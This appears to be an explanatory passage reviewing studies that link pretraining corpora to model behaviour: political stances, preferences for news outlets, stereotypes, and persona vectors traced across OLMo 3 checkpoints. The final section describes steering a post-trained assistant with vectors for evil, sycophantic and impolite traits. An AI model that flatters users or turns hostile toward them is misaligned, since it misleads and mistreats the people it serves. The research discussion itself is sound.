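The average is 0.88, but five of the seven rows are for OLMo 3. With one pretraining result per model family, the average is 0.82. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers.

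Each correlation rests on only eight policies and may be less informative than that number suggests. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position for four of them and the right-wing position for the other four. Any left-leaning model will therefore tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, as all the corpora do. A hypothetical model with no knowledge of particular policies could score +0.3 on every left-wing one and −0.3 on every right-wing one. Based on the published counts, its stances would correlate at 0.90 with those of The Pile, Pythia's corpus, and at 0.91 with those of RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's corpus. The correlations for the actual Pythia and Falcon 2 are lower.

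So the correlations mostly show that the corpora and the models both lean left. Flipping the sign of the four right-wing policies and correlating again could show whether a model leans furthest left on the same issues as its corpus. One result suggests it does, since most of the models and most of the datasets have only a weak stance on law and order. But The Pile and RefinedWeb have an even weaker stance on migration.

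The data can't show that a model's stances follow its own corpus rather than another model's, because the corpora's stances are too similar. Those of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of The Pile and RefinedWeb at 0.997. Falcon 2's stances must therefore correlate at 0.84 or more with The Pile, even though it wasn't trained on The Pile.

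If there is a dose effect, model families trained on more left-leaning corpora should lean further left. The Pile had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content among the pretraining corpora, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, was the only model that leaned slightly towards restricting migration, and it had no significant stance on four of the eight policies. This is only weak evidence against a dose effect, because the comparison covers three families and one of them struggled to answer the questions. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as associative, not causal.

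An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* by Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), covered more questions, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched five corpora for documents about each case, had a Llama model rate how far each document supported the ruling, and asked eight chat models for their own views. The views of two versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated with the ratings of documents in their training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63.

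Those correlations are lower than the ones for eight policies, though still highly significant. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, correlated significantly with Dolma and also correlated with two other web corpora. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly even with the corpora closest to its own training data, perhaps because much of that data was not in English.

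Xu and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from which correlation is larger. One Llama 3 model's answers correlated at 0.53 with the corpus nearest to its training data and at 0.48 with the views of surveyed Democrats. The difference was not significant in a test for correlations that share a variable.

### Mentions are not opinions

Counting how often a corpus mentions something is simpler than judging stances, but it can fail completely. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news articles with the same content but different outlets named as the source, and asked which article better met journalistic standards. Many of the models strongly preferred some outlets to others, and those models mostly agreed on which ones.

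The researchers then searched ten pretraining corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. The tested models' own training data is not public, so the researchers used these corpora as stand-ins, which probably contain much of the same web text.

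The counting learner would fail to match them too, if it were given only mentions. Take two invented outlets:

| | Documents mentioning standards | Favourable | Learned rate of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Outlet B | 400 | 300 | 75% |

Outlet A has 25 times as many mentions and a much worse reputation. People often bring up journalistic standards to accuse somebody of breaking them, so a high count may even be a bad sign. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Ceron and colleagues counted support and opposition separately, while Khan and colleagues counted mentions, which can express either.

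Preferences also depend on context, which a raw count misses along with sentiment. When the models chose papers for a seminar, they picked one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health but 19% of the time if it was computer vision. One total for the journal can't predict both figures. The same source can also go by several names. One small GPT model preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle, so a search for only one name would give a misleading estimate of the dose.

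Post-training can also change a model's preferences independently of its pretraining corpus. Two of the tested models started from the same Llama base model, one with Meta's instruction tuning and the other with training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Their preferences differed markedly. No statistic about the pretraining corpus can explain that difference, because both models shared the same corpus.

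### Stereotypes and assigned mixtures

Frequency should be a better predictor when the test is about which words occur together. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they measured how much more often than chance each adjective occurred with the subject (here "Italy") in a sample of the model's training corpus, and whether the model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

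The two measures were positively correlated in OLMo 2 and Pythia models of about a billion parameters, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation before training, and it became consistently significant from step 2,000, so the network's design and random starting state are unlikely to explain it. The result doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed some of the training text.

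For that, Yahia and colleagues turned to 25 models whose developers had deliberately varied the pretraining data. Five of them form a response curve, with web text from one corpus, DCLM-Baseline, replacing text from another, Dolma 1.7:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | Stereotyped choices |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 61.9% |

The curve may be flat, although Yahia and colleagues call it non-monotonic. Ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.84 points on this test. With that much noise, scores from five identical mixtures would typically span about 2 points, and the scores from these five mixtures span 2.5. Scores for single types of bias are even noisier, with those for stereotypes about physical appearance ranging over 19 points between seeds.

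Removing Reddit from the corpus moved gender bias closer to neutral on both of the study's benchmarks, but racial bias moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. A correlation between word patterns and stereotypes within one corpus therefore poorly predicts the effect of changing the corpus. Two large web corpora may contain much the same stereotypes, in which case swapping one for the other barely changes the model's exposure to them.

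### Checkpoints as rising doses

Researchers can also compare a model's saved checkpoints, each trained on more text than the one before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed persona vectors at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3, from 4.2 billion tokens to the finished base model at 6.08 trillion. They added each vector to the activations of the fully post-trained assistant and had a judge score from 0 to 100 how strongly its answers showed the vector's trait.

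| Trait | First vector found | Begins to steer the finished assistant | Effect of the final base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion tokens | 29.4 billion (+1.4) | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion | 12.6 billion (+4.7) | +7.1 |
| Impolite | 12.6 billion | 2.97 trillion (+6.3) | +9.6 |
| Humorous | 21 billion | 2.97 trillion (+1.3) | +1.2 |

*"Begins to steer" means the first statistically significant effect of at least one point.*

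The vectors' effects varied widely by trait. The sycophancy vector from 21 billion tokens shifted the assistant's sycophancy by 6.4 points, almost as much as the one from the end of training. The first evil vector had a significant effect of only 0.09 points, and later ones grew stronger unevenly. The first rudeness vector raised rudeness by 17 points in the checkpoint it came from, but no rudeness vector reliably affected the finished assistant until nearly halfway through pretraining.

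The weak results for humour are harder to interpret because Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the humour vector less strongly to keep the text coherent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the base checkpoints, so the results for those checkpoints are not a side effect of disturbing the network.

In Apertus, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, the effect of the rudeness vector on the finished assistant also jumped, from 9 points at 2.1 trillion tokens to 29 at 2.94 trillion. The jump came at a similar token count to the one in OLMo 3, but only a fifth of the way through Apertus's training. Two models are too few to tell whether the number of tokens determines when the jump happens.

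These figures count all the text a model had trained on, including recipes and football reports, not just the evil, rude or funny text. If one document in a thousand were rude, 12.6 billion tokens would contain about 12.6 million tokens of rude documents, but nobody has measured the share. As long as the mix stays the same, supporting and competing text grow in proportion, so the counting learner's rate would never change. A trait that appears later may be rarer in the corpus, or it may need more skill with language, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest for humour.

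The growing effect on the assistant has another possible explanation. The earliest vectors point in a different direction from the final ones, with a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is identical. Training keeps reorganising the network, so an early vector may fit the finished assistant poorly no matter how much text about the trait the model had already seen.

To turn this into a dose experiment, researchers could pretrain two copies of a model on the same corpus, but with half of the rude documents removed for one copy, and save checkpoints often. If creating the vector takes a fixed amount of rude text, it should appear after about twice as many tokens in the copy trained on the filtered corpus. Both runs could stop at around 30 billion tokens, half a percent of OLMo 3's pretraining.
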